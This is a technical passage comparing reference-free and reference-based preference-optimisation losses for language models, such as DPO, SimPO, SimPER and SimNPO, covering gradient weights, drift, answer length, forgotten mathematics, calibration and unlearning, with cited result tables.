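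Longer training doesn't always hurt performance. Liu and colleagues note that the developers of Zephyr, an earlier model trained with DPO for three epochs, saw signs of overfitting but no loss of performance, and kept the final checkpoint. Zephyr used a $\beta$ of 0.1, a fairly strong restraint compared with the values in the sweep above. This fits the finding that early peaks occur mainly when the restraint is weak.

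The decline was not visible in the usual training statistics. Rafailov and colleagues found that, for DPO and SLiC, the win rate had little or no correlation with the share of pairs that the implied reward ranked correctly. For IPO, the correlation was weak and came entirely from differences in model size. The training loss was no better a guide, so a developer watching only these numbers could have kept training a model that was already getting worse.

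## Training losses that have no reference model

In DPO, a preference pair loses influence as the policy's margin passes the reference model's. A loss without a reference model needs another way to limit how long each pair affects the policy. Some losses use a logistic curve with a fixed target, and others use a hinge, which removes a pair's influence completely once its margin is large enough. Several also add an SFT term that raises the probability of the chosen response.

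### Why developers drop the reference model

Meng and colleagues designed SimPO partly to remove a mismatch between training and generation. DPO rewards a response for becoming more probable than it was under the reference model, but the policy generates text using only its own probabilities. After DPO training, the policy still gives the rejected response a higher average log-probability per token in about half of the pairs.

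This mismatch isn't necessarily a fault. Even under the optimal policy for the RLHF objective, a good response that started out rare can stay less likely than a mediocre but common one. Average log-probability also only approximates what guides generation. It is commonly used to rank candidates in beam search, which keeps several partial responses at once, but Meng and colleagues produced their AlpacaEval 2 answers by sampling one token at a time, without computing an average.

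The other reason to drop the reference model is to save time and memory. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on eight H100 GPUs, SimPO took roughly 20% less time than a standard DPO implementation and used about 10% less peak memory per GPU. The memory saving is modest because a frozen model needs no gradients or optimiser state. A footnote in the SimPO paper notes that DPO can be just as memory-efficient if developers run the reference model separately from preference training, although this isn't standard practice. The reference model never changes, so they can calculate its log-probabilities in advance and store two numbers for each pair.

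### A uniform reference model, and CPO

One example pair is enough to compare the losses. Both responses have 100 tokens, and the policy gives the chosen response an average log-probability of $a_w = -1.0$ nats per token and the rejected one $a_l = -1.2$. Their total log-probabilities are −100 and −120 nats, so the margin $m_\theta$ is 20 nats and the policy already ranks the pair correctly.

The simplest way to remove the reference model from DPO is to replace it with a uniform distribution, which gives every response the same probability. The reference margin is then zero on every pair, and the loss becomes

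$$\ell_{\mathrm{uniform}} = -\log \sigma(\beta\, m_\theta)$$

The RLHF objective behind this loss still contains a penalty, which is the KL divergence from a uniform distribution over $N$ responses. This equals $\log N$ minus the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its responses are, so the penalty preserves variety but does not keep the policy close to the starting model. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the optimum at $\beta = 0.5$ is about 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11 wherever training starts. A and C are equally probable at this optimum, although the starting model made A 2.5 times as probable as C.

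This is the reference-free logistic loss from the earlier comparison with DPO, with the weight $\sigma(-\beta\, m_\theta)$ and a bias towards longer responses. The weight shrinks as the margin rises above zero, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it starts at only 0.12 for the example pair.

At $\beta = 1$, $\sigma(m_\theta)$ is the probability that the policy would produce the chosen response if it could produce only one of the two. The loss above is the negative logarithm of that probability. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* proposes maximising the probability itself, which changes the weight to $\sigma(m_\theta)\,\sigma(-m_\theta)$. This weight peaks at 0.25 when the margin is zero and falls toward zero as the margin moves in either direction. At a margin of −5, it is 0.007, compared with 0.993 for the logarithmic loss, so badly misranked pairs have almost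 no influence. The method replaces the reference model with added training on SFT and pretraining data.

CPO (Contrastive Preference Optimization), which has performed well in machine translation, combines the uniform-reference loss with an SFT term:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{CPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta\, m_\theta) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

The comparison term's effect fades as before, but the SFT term keeps its weight $\lambda$ throughout training, and its effect on the model shrinks only as the chosen response's probability approaches 1. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$ in this formula, the SFT term's gradient on the chosen response's log-probability is about 80 times as large as the comparison term's. Averaging the SFT term over 100 tokens would make the two about equal, so this implementation choice can determine which term dominates CPO training.

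### Hinge losses

SLiC-HF (Sequence Likelihood Calibration with Human Feedback) uses a hinge:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{SLiC\text{-}HF}} = \max(0,\; \delta - m_\theta) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$$

The comparison term applies its full gradient to a pair until the pair's margin reaches $\delta$, and no gradient after that. With $\delta = 1$, the example pair's margin is already past $\delta$, so only the SFT term still trains the model. According to the DPO survey by Liu and colleagues, the SFT term's target $y^*$ is either a high-quality supervised response or the top-ranked response generated by the SFT model. It need not be the pair's chosen response, though Meng and colleagues used that one. The over-optimisation experiments described earlier used a different version of the SLiC loss that included a reference model.

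RRHF (Rank Responses to align Human Feedback) places the hinge at zero and compares averages instead of totals. It can also use more than two responses to a prompt:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{RRHF}} = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\; a_i - a_j) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $a_i$ is its average log-probability per token, and $y^*$ is the response with the highest reward. Four responses with different rewards give six comparisons. Each comparison stops changing the policy once the policy ranks the two responses correctly, however small the gap. In the example, the comparison again contributes nothing.

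A hinge loss limits how far training pushes a pair more strictly than a logistic loss does, but only in the comparison term. The SFT term keeps changing the model after every pair is in the right order.

### SimPO

SimPO compares averages and adds a target margin $\gamma$:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(a_w - a_l) - \gamma\big)$$

SimPO's gradient weight is $\sigma(\gamma - \beta(a_w - a_l))$. The weight is 0.5 when the gap in average log-probability, $a_w - a_l$, equals $\gamma/\beta$, and it keeps shrinking as the gap grows but never reaches zero. SimPO has no SFT term.

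Dividing by length also changes each token's influence. A token in a 50-token response gets four times the weight of a token in a 200-token response. DPO gives every token the same weight, so long responses have more influence in total.

The best settings varied a good deal between models. The last two columns of this table follow from the values of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ that Meng and colleagues used:

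| Starting model | β | γ | Gap per token at weight 0.5 (nats) | Total gap at weight 0.1, for 100-token responses (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 190 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 100 |
| Llama-3-Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 160 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 144 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, relabelled data | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 52 |

The "Base" models had only a short SFT stage on public data, while the "Instruct" models are the developers' own instruction-tuned releases. In the last row, a stronger reward model chose the preferred responses. With these labels, SimPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 44.7% to 53.7%, and DPO's rose from 40.3% to 48.2%. Better labels probably explain much of SimPO's gain, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the larger $\beta$.

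### ORPO and SimPER

ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) and SimPER both use $p = e^{a}$, the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. In the example, $p_w$ is 0.37 and $p_l$ is 0.30. ORPO compares the odds $p/(1-p)$ and adds an SFT term:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\log p_w - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{p_w}{1-p_w} - \log \frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\right)$$

The weight inside the comparison is 0.5 when the odds are equal and 0.1 when the chosen response's odds are nine times the rejected one's. In the example it starts at 0.43. If the chosen response's probability stays the same, the weight reaches 0.1 when the total gap is about 180 nats. Unlike the comparison, the SFT term doesn't shrink when the policy ranks the pair correctly. It lets developers use ORPO without a separate SFT stage, though Meng and colleagues got better results by starting from an SFT model.

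Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SimPER*, removed the logistic function and every adjustable setting from the loss:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{SimPER}} = -p_w + p_l$$

Perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text, is $1/p$, so SimPER lowers the perplexity of the chosen response and raises that of the rejected one. Differentiating gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell_{\mathrm{SimPER}} = -\,p_w \nabla_\theta\, a_w + p_l \nabla_\theta\, a_l$$

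SimPER weights each response by its own $p$. In the example, the weights start at 0.37 and 0.30. If the rejected response falls to −3 nats per token, its weight drops to 0.05 and training has little further effect on it. A chosen response that starts at −3 gets the same small weight, so SimPER is slow to learn good responses to which the model assigns low probability.

SimPO gives the chosen and rejected responses' averages the same weight, while SimPER gives less weight to the response that is already less probable. Xiao and colleagues argue that DPO and SimPO push ever harder against a rejected response as its probability approaches zero, because their gradients divide by that probability. This overstates the problem, since the gradient of the probability also shrinks and largely cancels the division. In their experiments on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the chosen responses lost less probability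 under SimPER than under SimPO at any setting they tried. SimPER's length-controlled win rate was also 0.9 to 5.7 points higher than SimPO's across four starting models.

### How far each loss pushes the same pair

A logistic loss has a gradient weight of 0.1 when the quantity inside $\sigma$ reaches $\log 9$, or about 2.2. For SimPO, this happens at a gap of $(\gamma + 2.2)/\beta$ nats per token. For DPO, it happens when the margin has risen by $2.2/\beta$ nats above the reference model's. The example pair starts with a total gap of 20 nats, and DPO's reference model is a copy of the starting model:

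| Loss | Weight at the start | Total gap at weight 0.1 (nats) | Rise needed (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO, β = 2, γ = 1 | 0.65 | 160 | 140 |
| SimPO, β = 10, γ = 3 | 0.73 | 52 | 32 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.50 | 42 | 22 |
| DPO, β = 0.01 | 0.50 | 240 | 220 |
| Uniform reference, β = 0.1 | 0.12 | 22 | 2 |

With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, SimPO keeps widening the gap between the chosen and rejected responses long after the policy ranks the pair correctly. Raising the chosen response's log-probability can contribute at most 100 of the extra 140 nats, because a log-probability can't rise above zero. At least 40 must come from making the rejected response less probable.

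The close match between SimPO at $\beta = 10$ and DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ is no accident. When both responses have $n$ tokens, the quantity inside SimPO's logistic function is

$$\beta\,(a_w - a_l) - \gamma = \frac{\beta}{n}\left(m_\theta - \frac{\gamma n}{\beta}\right)$$

When both responses have $n$ tokens, the SimPO loss has the same form as the DPO loss, with $\beta/n$ in place of DPO's $\beta$ and a fixed target of $\gamma n/\beta$ in place of the reference margin. For 100-token responses, SimPO at $\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 3$ is equivalent to DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ with a target of 30 nats on every pair, and SimPO at $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$ is equivalent to DPO at $\beta = 0.02$ with a target of 50 nats.

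How long a preference pair keeps changing the policy depends as much on the scale settings as on whether the loss has a reference model. DPO with a beta of 0.01, the best value for Mistral 7B in the sweep described earlier, allows a larger rise than either version of SimPO in the table. Whether a loss is reference-free is therefore a poor guide, on its own, to how strongly it restrains the policy.

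The reference model still makes a difference on pairs that the starting model ranks badly, because of the premature satisfaction described earlier. If the example pair had started with a gap of −50 nats, DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ would still need to raise the gap by only 22 nats, which would leave the pair misranked. SimPO at $\beta = 10$ would need to raise it by 102 nats. SimPO's fixed target therefore corrects such pairs, but it moves the policy much further.

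On Mistral-Base, Meng and colleagues found that raising $\beta$ lowered the KL divergence from the starting model both with a reference model (DPO) and without one (SimPO), though more sharply under DPO. Smaller values of $\beta$ gave better AlpacaEval 2 scores despite the higher divergence, and they suggest that staying close to a weak starting model may not help. They also warn that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while the model's output degenerates, although they saw no collapse with well-tuned settings.

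### Removing parts of SimPO

To find out which parts of SimPO matter, Meng and colleagues trained one version without length normalisation and another with $\gamma = 0$. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems scored without a correction for length:

| Training | Mistral-Base: AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral-Base: Arena-Hard | Mistral-Instruct: AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral-Instruct: Arena-Hard |
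|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.4 | 1.3 | 17.1 | 12.6 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 10.4 | 26.8 | 16.3 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 16.6 | 32.1 | 21.0 |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9 | 9.4 | 19.1 | 16.3 |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8 | 11.7 | 30.9 | 20.5 |

Length normalisation matters most. Without it, SimPO did worse than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 with both starting models, and the outputs contained long, repetitive passages. Removing it made Mistral-Base's answers about 26% longer on AlpacaEval 2. Mistral-Instruct's answers became 26% longer on Arena-Hard but slightly shorter on AlpacaEval 2, so extra length can't account for the whole loss of quality.

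After training, SimPO without length normalisation still tended to give the rejected response the higher reward when the chosen response was shorter. Full SimPO gave the chosen response the higher reward whatever the difference in length.

Removing the normalisation also changes the scale of the loss. For 100-token responses, a $\beta$ of 2 applied to totals is equivalent to a $\beta$ of 200 applied to averages. The gradient weight then behaves almost like that of a hinge loss, so part of the drop could come from the change in scale unless $\beta$ is adjusted to match.

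SimPER provides a second test, and it avoids the difficulty over $\beta$ because it has no such setting. When Xiao and colleagues removed length normalisation from SimPER, Llama-3-Base's score fell from 51.0 to 44.3 on the mathematics test GSM8K and from 62.6 to 46.9 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Adding a reference model to SimPER also lowered most benchmark scores, including TruthfulQA, which fell to 50.8. A reference model therefore does not always improve a loss that already corrects for length.

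The target margin had a smaller and less consistent effect. Setting $\gamma$ to zero lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score of Mistral-Base by 4.7 points but that of Mistral-Instruct by only 1.2. The tuned values of $\gamma$ were 1.6 and 0.3, respectively, so setting it to zero was a smaller change for Mistral-Instruct.

As Meng and colleagues raised SimPO's target margin $\gamma$, the trained model ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate rose and then fell. The average log-probability of the chosen responses also fell. A higher target margin widens the gap between two responses without ensuring that the chosen one becomes more probable.

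### Reference-free losses in released models

LG AI Research, the AI laboratory of the South Korean company LG, has used reference-free losses in several models released in 2025 and 2026. Its *EXAONE 4.0* (2025) describes models with 1.2 billion and 32 billion parameters. After reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, the developers trained both models with SimPER in two stages, on pairs drawn from the models' own responses. The first stage favoured the shortest correct answer, to save tokens, and the second favoured responses that scored well on human preferences and kept to one language. They reused some first-stage data in the second stage to keep training stable.

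The report says that LG chose SimPER from among various reference-free methods but doesn't explain why it wanted a reference-free method. In the preceding reinforcement learning stage, LG did use a reference model, in a KL penalty meant to preserve abilities learned during SFT.

LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026) extends SimPER to groups of responses for a model with 236 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are active for any one token. The new loss, GrouPER, takes $G$ responses to each prompt from the model as it stood before this stage:

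$$\ell_{\mathrm{GrouPER}} = -\frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\, p_i$$

The score $A_i$ comes from rules and from a model that grades responses against a rubric. LG rescales the scores within each group so that the best response gets +1 and the worst gets −1. For example, rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 become 1, 0.14, −0.14 and −1. A group of nearly equal responses therefore gets scores as extreme as a group with large differences in quality. With two responses, the loss is half of SimPER's.

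LG said it aimed to preserve reasoning ability while improving chat, safety, instruction-following, tool use and creative writing. This time it also dropped the KL penalty from reinforcement learning, to improve performance and avoid unnecessary computation. K-EXAONE is far larger than the 7-to-9-billion-parameter models in the SimPO experiments, so reference-free training is practical at K-EXAONE's scale. But its benchmark scores reflect the whole training process, so they can't be used to measure how much drift the preference stage caused.

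LG used a reference model again for part of its next release. According to LG AI Research's *EXAONE 4.5 Technical Report* (2026), the developers used DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ for vision tasks because the reference model makes optimisation stable. For text, they used GrouPER with groups of four because it makes better use of data with several rejected responses per prompt. These reasons differ from those behind SimPO, which was motivated by saving memory and by the mismatch between training and generation.

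## How models fail when the reference model is removed

Without a reference model in the loss, the policy could in principle drift until its output is useless. Researchers have found several kinds of damage after such training. But models trained with DPO, which uses a reference model, show many of the same faults. We can therefore attribute a failure to the missing reference model only if DPO avoids it under comparable settings.

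### Little measured drift in tuned SimPO models

Meng and colleagues describe SimPO's KL divergence from the starting model as "reasonably small", which is the best evidence that removing the reference model need not cause a collapse.

They measured this divergence on held-out chosen responses. For Mistral-Base, those responses came from a public dataset rather than the policy, so the measurement could miss bad text that only the policy writes. If a policy started to produce gibberish one time in ten but otherwise stayed the same, each chosen response would keep 90% of its old probability and lose only about 0.1 nats of log-probability. An estimate based on those log-probabilities would hardly change.

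A small divergence also didn't prevent forgetting. With its tuned settings, SimPO lowered Mistral-Base's score on the mathematics test GSM8K from 28.1% to 22.2%. DPO, which uses a reference model, lowered it to 21.8%, so the reference model didn't reduce the loss here.

### Low loss with useless output

SimPO allows the reward hacking that Meng and colleagues warn about because its loss depends only on the gap between two average log-probabilities, not on how high they are.

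In the earlier example pair, both responses have 100 tokens and the policy gives them averages of −1.0 and −1.2 nats. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the SimPO loss is 1.04. If training lowered the averages to −5 and −7, the loss would fall to 0.05, but a typical token of the chosen response would have a probability below 1%. The policy would almost never write text like the chosen response, and the loss does not measure what it would write instead.

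DPO would also reward this change. The chosen response has lost 400 nats and the rejected one 580, so the margin has grown by 180 nats, which at $\beta = 0.1$ brings the DPO loss almost to zero. This is an extreme case of the likelihood displacement described earlier, and it can happen even with a reference model.

The DPO and SimPO losses would differ more if the data compared every possible response and recorded how often people preferred each one. DPO's optimum would then depend on the starting model's probabilities, while SimPO's would not. Real datasets fall far short of this, with only a handful of responses per prompt.

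Meng and colleagues note that SimPO does not explicitly consider safety or honesty, and that their training data was mainly about helpfulness. Adding a reference model would not solve this problem, since DPO, which uses one, more than halved a Llama model's refusal rate in the experiment by Razin and colleagues.

### Longer answers

Length is where the missing reference model has the clearest effect. CPO has the bias towards longer responses that DPO's reference model largely cancels. The table gives average answer lengths on AlpacaEval 2 in the experiments by Meng and colleagues:

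| Starting model | Before training | DPO | SimPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 914 | 1,477 | 1,868 | 1,827 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 1,676 | 1,808 | 2,193 | 3,245 |
| Llama-3-Base | 1,082 | 1,585 | 1,795 | 2,495 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 1,920 | 1,883 | 1,825 | 2,166 |

CPO's answers were longer than DPO's with every starting model, and 79% longer with Mistral-Instruct. The extra length may have raised CPO's scores on Arena-Hard, which doesn't correct for length. With Mistral-Instruct, CPO beat SimPO on Arena-Hard, 22.6% to 21.0%, but lost by 8 points on the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2.

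SimPO divides a response's log-probability by its length, and without that step its output becomes long and repetitive. With it, the answers ranged from 3% shorter to 26% longer than DPO's. Length normalisation therefore replaces much of what the reference model does in DPO, without requiring a second model.

### Forgotten mathematics

The most widely discussed damage is to mathematics. Meng and colleagues tested nine losses on GSM8K in 2024. Two of them are new here: R-DPO is DPO with a penalty on length, and KTO learns from responses marked individually as good or bad. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

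| Loss | Reference model | SFT term | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 28.1 | 40.5 | 46.3 | 68.7 |
| DPO | Yes | No | 21.8 | 40.3 | 38.7 | 49.8 |
| R-DPO | Yes | No | 18.1 | 37.0 | 39.3 | 43.9 |
| IPO | Yes | No | 27.1 | 39.4 | 22.7 | 58.2 |
| KTO | Yes | No | 38.5 | 38.8 | 39.0 | 57.0 |
| SimPO | No | No | 22.2 | 35.3 | 31.5 | 50.7 |
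| RRHF | No | Yes | 4.8 | 37.8 | 44.3 | 66.1 |
| SLiC-HF | No | Yes | 33.7 | 39.7 | 48.8 | 66.6 |
| CPO | No | Yes | 33.1 | 38.7 | 46.9 | 67.4 |
| ORPO | No | Yes | 42.2 | 36.9 | 50.0 | 64.6 |

Using a reference model does not appear to have protected mathematical ability on Llama-3-Instruct. Scores dropped by 10 to 25 points with the losses that use one, but by 4 points or less with four of the five reference-free losses. With SimPO, the fifth, they dropped by 18 points, slightly less than with DPO. SimPO did worse than DPO on the other two models, by 5 points on Mistral-Instruct and 7 points on Llama-3-Base.

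Whether the loss includes an SFT term predicts the results better. With one exception, models trained with such a term scored no more than about 4 points below the starting model. The exception is the worst result in the table, RRHF's fall from 28.1% to 4.8% on Mistral-Base. RRHF also lost 6 points there on ARC, a set of school science questions, so the damage went beyond arithmetic.

The models with an SFT term may also have forgotten less because they changed less. On Llama-3-Instruct, their length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2 rose by only 1 to 5 points, compared with 14 for DPO and 19 for SimPO. Across all nine losses on that model, the correlation between the gain on AlpacaEval 2 and the fall on GSM8K is 0.91. It is 0.66 for Mistral-Instruct and only 0.19 for Mistral-Base, where the model trained with RRHF improved little in conversation but still lost most of its mathematical ability.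 The trade-off between chat quality and mathematics therefore looks strong for Llama-3-Instruct but doubtful for Mistral-Base.

Meng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method, which makes the comparison fairer. The learning rate strongly affects how much Llama-3-Instruct forgets, so these scores reflect the particular training runs as well as the loss functions.

Meng and colleagues offer several possible reasons why preference training would harm mathematical performance in particular, including the training data, the settings and a mismatch between the chat formats used in training and testing. They also point to pairs of mathematical answers that differ by one token, such as "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 + 2 = 5". A loss can widen the margin between two such answers without making the correct one more probable. Any of these problems could affect DPO as well as SimPO.

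Other abilities declined less or improved. On Llama-3-Instruct, SimPO lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 67.1% to 65.6%, and DPO left it almost unchanged. Both raised the score on TruthfulQA, from 51.7% to 60.7% for SimPO and 59.0% for DPO. Checking only these two tests would not have revealed the 18-point loss in mathematics.

A newer comparison weakens the case against SimPO a little. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, report these GSM8K scores:

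| Loss | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.8 | 55.5 |
| R-DPO | 42.6 | 54.9 |
| SimPO | 36.6 | 53.0 |
| α-DPO | 29.3 | 45.4 |
| GAPO | 40.3 | 56.0 |

SimPO again trails DPO on the mathematics test, but the gap on Llama-3-Base is 2.5 points instead of the 7 in the 2024 table. Both scores are also higher than in that table, by 17 points for DPO and 21 for SimPO. The AlpacaEval 2 scores in the two papers match to the decimal, so the models are probably the same and the two teams probably ran the mathematics test differently. If so, the testing procedure affected the scores more than the choice between DPO and SimPO did.

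The lowest scores belong to α-DPO, which does have a reference, a blend of the starting model and the changing policy. GAPO, the method that Cho and colleagues propose, has no frozen copy of the starting model. For each batch of pairs, it shifts the policy's weights slightly in the direction that most reduces the average margin, then measures how much each pair's margin drops:

$$\Gamma_i = M_i(\theta) - M_i(\tilde\theta), \qquad \ell_i = -\log \sigma(\beta\,\Gamma_i - \gamma)$$

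Here $M_i$ is the pair's margin in average log-probability per token, $\theta$ is the current weights, and $\tilde\theta$ is the shifted weights, which the loss treats as constant. A pair whose margin drops sharply gets a smaller update. The comparison point moves with the policy, so nothing keeps the policy close to where it started. GAPO still scored within 2 points of DPO on both models, so a model can evidently keep its mathematical ability without a frozen reference. GAPO also beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2.

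### Confident errors

A model can also become too sure of wrong answers. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models 22,267 factual questions and counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95. A filter that rejects uncertain answers lets these errors through.

They also computed the expected calibration error, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated model. To compute it, they grouped answers by the model's confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps.

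The starting model was Mistral-7B-Instruct. Huang and colleagues trained it for one epoch on 3,000 preference pairs with each loss:

| Training | Confident errors | Accuracy | Calibration error | Entropy of first answer token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1,615 | 47.8% | 0.357 | 0.91 |
| DPO, β = 0.2 | 1,595 | 47.4% | 0.370 | 0.84 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 1,641 | 47.1% | 0.378 | 0.80 |
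| DPO, β = 0.05 | 1,701 | 46.8% | 0.389 | 0.74 |
| SimPO, γ = 1 | 1,687 | 45.4% | 0.390 | 0.99 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the reference model has a stabilising role, but their evidence on confident errors is weak. SimPO, which has no reference model, made 46 more confident errors than DPO at $\beta = 0.1$, a difference of 0.2% of the questions, and 14 fewer than DPO at $\beta = 0.05$. The paper also gives the count for DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ as 1,641 in one place and 1,630 in another, so differences of this size deserve caution.

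The drop in accuracy is more convincing. SimPO lost 2.4 points, while DPO lost at most 1.0. SimPO's larger drop also appears to account for most of its worse calibration. If the model is overconfident in every group, the calibration error equals average confidence minus accuracy, which puts average confidence at about 83.5% before training, 84.4% after SimPO and 84.9% after DPO at $\beta = 0.1$. On this estimate, DPO raised confidence more than SimPO did.

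Entropy rose under SimPO but fell under DPO, which fits this reading. SimPO therefore made the first token of a factual answer more varied, though this is only weak evidence about variety in longer text.

Even the loss of accuracy may come from the settings. Huang and colleagues trained all the models under identical conditions and report a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$. That is ten times the rate that Meng and colleagues chose for SimPO on an earlier version of the same model, and five times the highest rate in their search. The target margin of 1.0 is also more than three times the value of 0.3 that Meng and colleagues chose by tuning. Tuning the settings for each method could change the results of the comparison.

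There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that a reference model prevents overconfidence. Suppose a pair concerns a fact that the starting model doesn't know, so that both responses are about equally improbable. The reference margin is then close to zero, and the DPO loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m_\theta - m_{\mathrm{ref}})\big) \approx -\log\sigma(\beta\, m_\theta)$$

This is the loss with a uniform reference model. Huang and colleagues argue that DPO produces overconfidence because its reference provides no useful target on questions where the model should stay unsure, and training keeps widening the margin. They think SimPO has the same structural weakness.

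Their longer runs support this. When DPO training continued on the same pairs, confident errors rose from 1,630 after one epoch to 2,409 after eight, and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. This change is much larger than the difference between DPO and SimPO after one epoch.

### Mislabelled pairs

Some preference labels are wrong, and the reference model affects how much influence they have. Suppose the starting model's average log-probability is 0.5 nats per token higher for the better of two responses. With the settings that Meng and colleagues used for Mistral-Instruct ($\beta = 2.5$, $\gamma = 0.3$), SimPO's gradient weight is 0.28 if the label is correct and 0.82 if it is wrong. DPO starts with a weight of 0.5 in both cases, so a mislabelled pair of this kind has more relative influence under SimPO.

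The effect reverses when the starting model ranks the worse response higher. SimPO then gives the correct label the larger weight. Starting models misrank nearly half of all pairs, so much of the disadvantage should cancel out.

Cho and colleagues swapped 20% of the labels at random and trained Mistral-Instruct on the result. SimPO then scored 25.1% on AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled), compared with an average of 31.4% over three runs on the original labels. Dr. DPO, a version of DPO designed for noisy labels, scored 27.4% after training on the swapped data. Its advantage over SimPO could come from that design as easily as from the reference model.

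### Collateral damage in unlearning

Unlearning trains a model to lose particular knowledge, such as private data, while keeping the rest. It is a harsher test of drift than ordinary preference training, because a loss that only makes certain text less probable doesn't determine which text should become more probable instead.

NPO (Negative Preference Optimization) adapts DPO to this task by keeping only the rejected response, here the text to forget, $y_f$:

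$$\ell_{\mathrm{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_f \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_f \mid x)}\right)$$

SimNPO removes the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token, $a_f$. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives its loss as

$$\ell_{\mathrm{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma(-\beta\, a_f - \gamma)$$

In NPO's gradient, the term that lowers a text's log-probability has weight $2\sigma(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}})$. This weight starts at 1 for every text and falls as the text becomes less probable than it was at the start of training. In SimNPO's gradient, the term that lowers the average log-probability per token, $a_f$, has weight $2\sigma(\beta a_f + \gamma)$, which depends on how probable the text is now. With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$, a memorised text at −0.1 nats per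 token gets a weight of 0.95, and a barely known text at −3 nats per token gets 0.09.

That could be an advantage, since it concentrates training on what the model knows best. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that the reference model biases NPO and limits how well the trained model forgets, so they introduced SimNPO. SimNPO outperformed NPO on three unlearning benchmarks (TOFU, MUSE and WMDP), and the forgotten material was harder to recover with further training.

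Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, got mixed results with stricter tests. One task was to forget 100 facts about obscure historical topics, such as the Cod Wars, and another was to forget ten famous people. They counted a question as still answered if the model got any paraphrase of it right. To measure usefulness, they had a language model compare the answers to ordinary requests before and after unlearning. A win rate of 0.50 means that the answers are as good as before:

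| Method | Reference model in the forgetting loss | Obscure facts: still answered | Obscure facts: win rate | Famous people: still answered | Famous people: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 76.0% | 0.50 | 78.6% | 0.50 |
| Gradient ascent | No | 0.0% | 0.00 | 2.3% | 0.01 |
| SimNPO | No | 32.0% | 0.10 | 42.7% | 0.47 |
| NPO | Yes | 6.0% | 0.27 | 50.4% | 0.48 |
| DPO | Yes | 32.0% | 0.42 | 42.0% | 0.20 |

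Gradient ascent lowers the log-probability of the unwanted text with no fading factor, and it destroyed both models. On the obscure facts, SimNPO was worse than NPO at both forgetting and staying useful. Its output was also highly repetitive, scoring 101 on a measure of variety, compared with 447 for NPO and 637 for the original model. The MMLU score fell only from 59.6% to 57.7%, because a model can pick the right option on a multiple-choice test without being able to write fluent text.

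On the famous people, SimNPO and NPO left the model equally useful, and SimNPO made it forget somewhat more. DPO had by far the lowest win rate of the three, even though it uses a reference model.

The training settings may explain why SimNPO failed on only one of the tasks. Singh and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each method. They chose $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for SimNPO and $9 \times 10^{-6}$ for NPO on the obscure facts, and $1 \times 10^{-5}$ for both on the famous people. For every method except gradient ascent, they also trained on material to retain. For the obscure facts, this material was short answers about related events, and SimNPO's retention loss had eight times the weight of its forgetting loss. The two losses had equal weight in NPO.

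SimNPO's formula weakened the forgetting signal further. The original model's answers about the obscure facts had an average log-probability of −1.78 nats per token, compared with −0.52 for a sample of questions about famous people. With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$, SimNPO's factor would start at 0.29 for the obscure facts and 0.75 for the famous people. Much of the run on obscure facts may therefore have trained the model to give short answers at a high learning rate, which could make a model repetitive with or without a reference model in its forgetting loss.

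## Small learning rates and short runs

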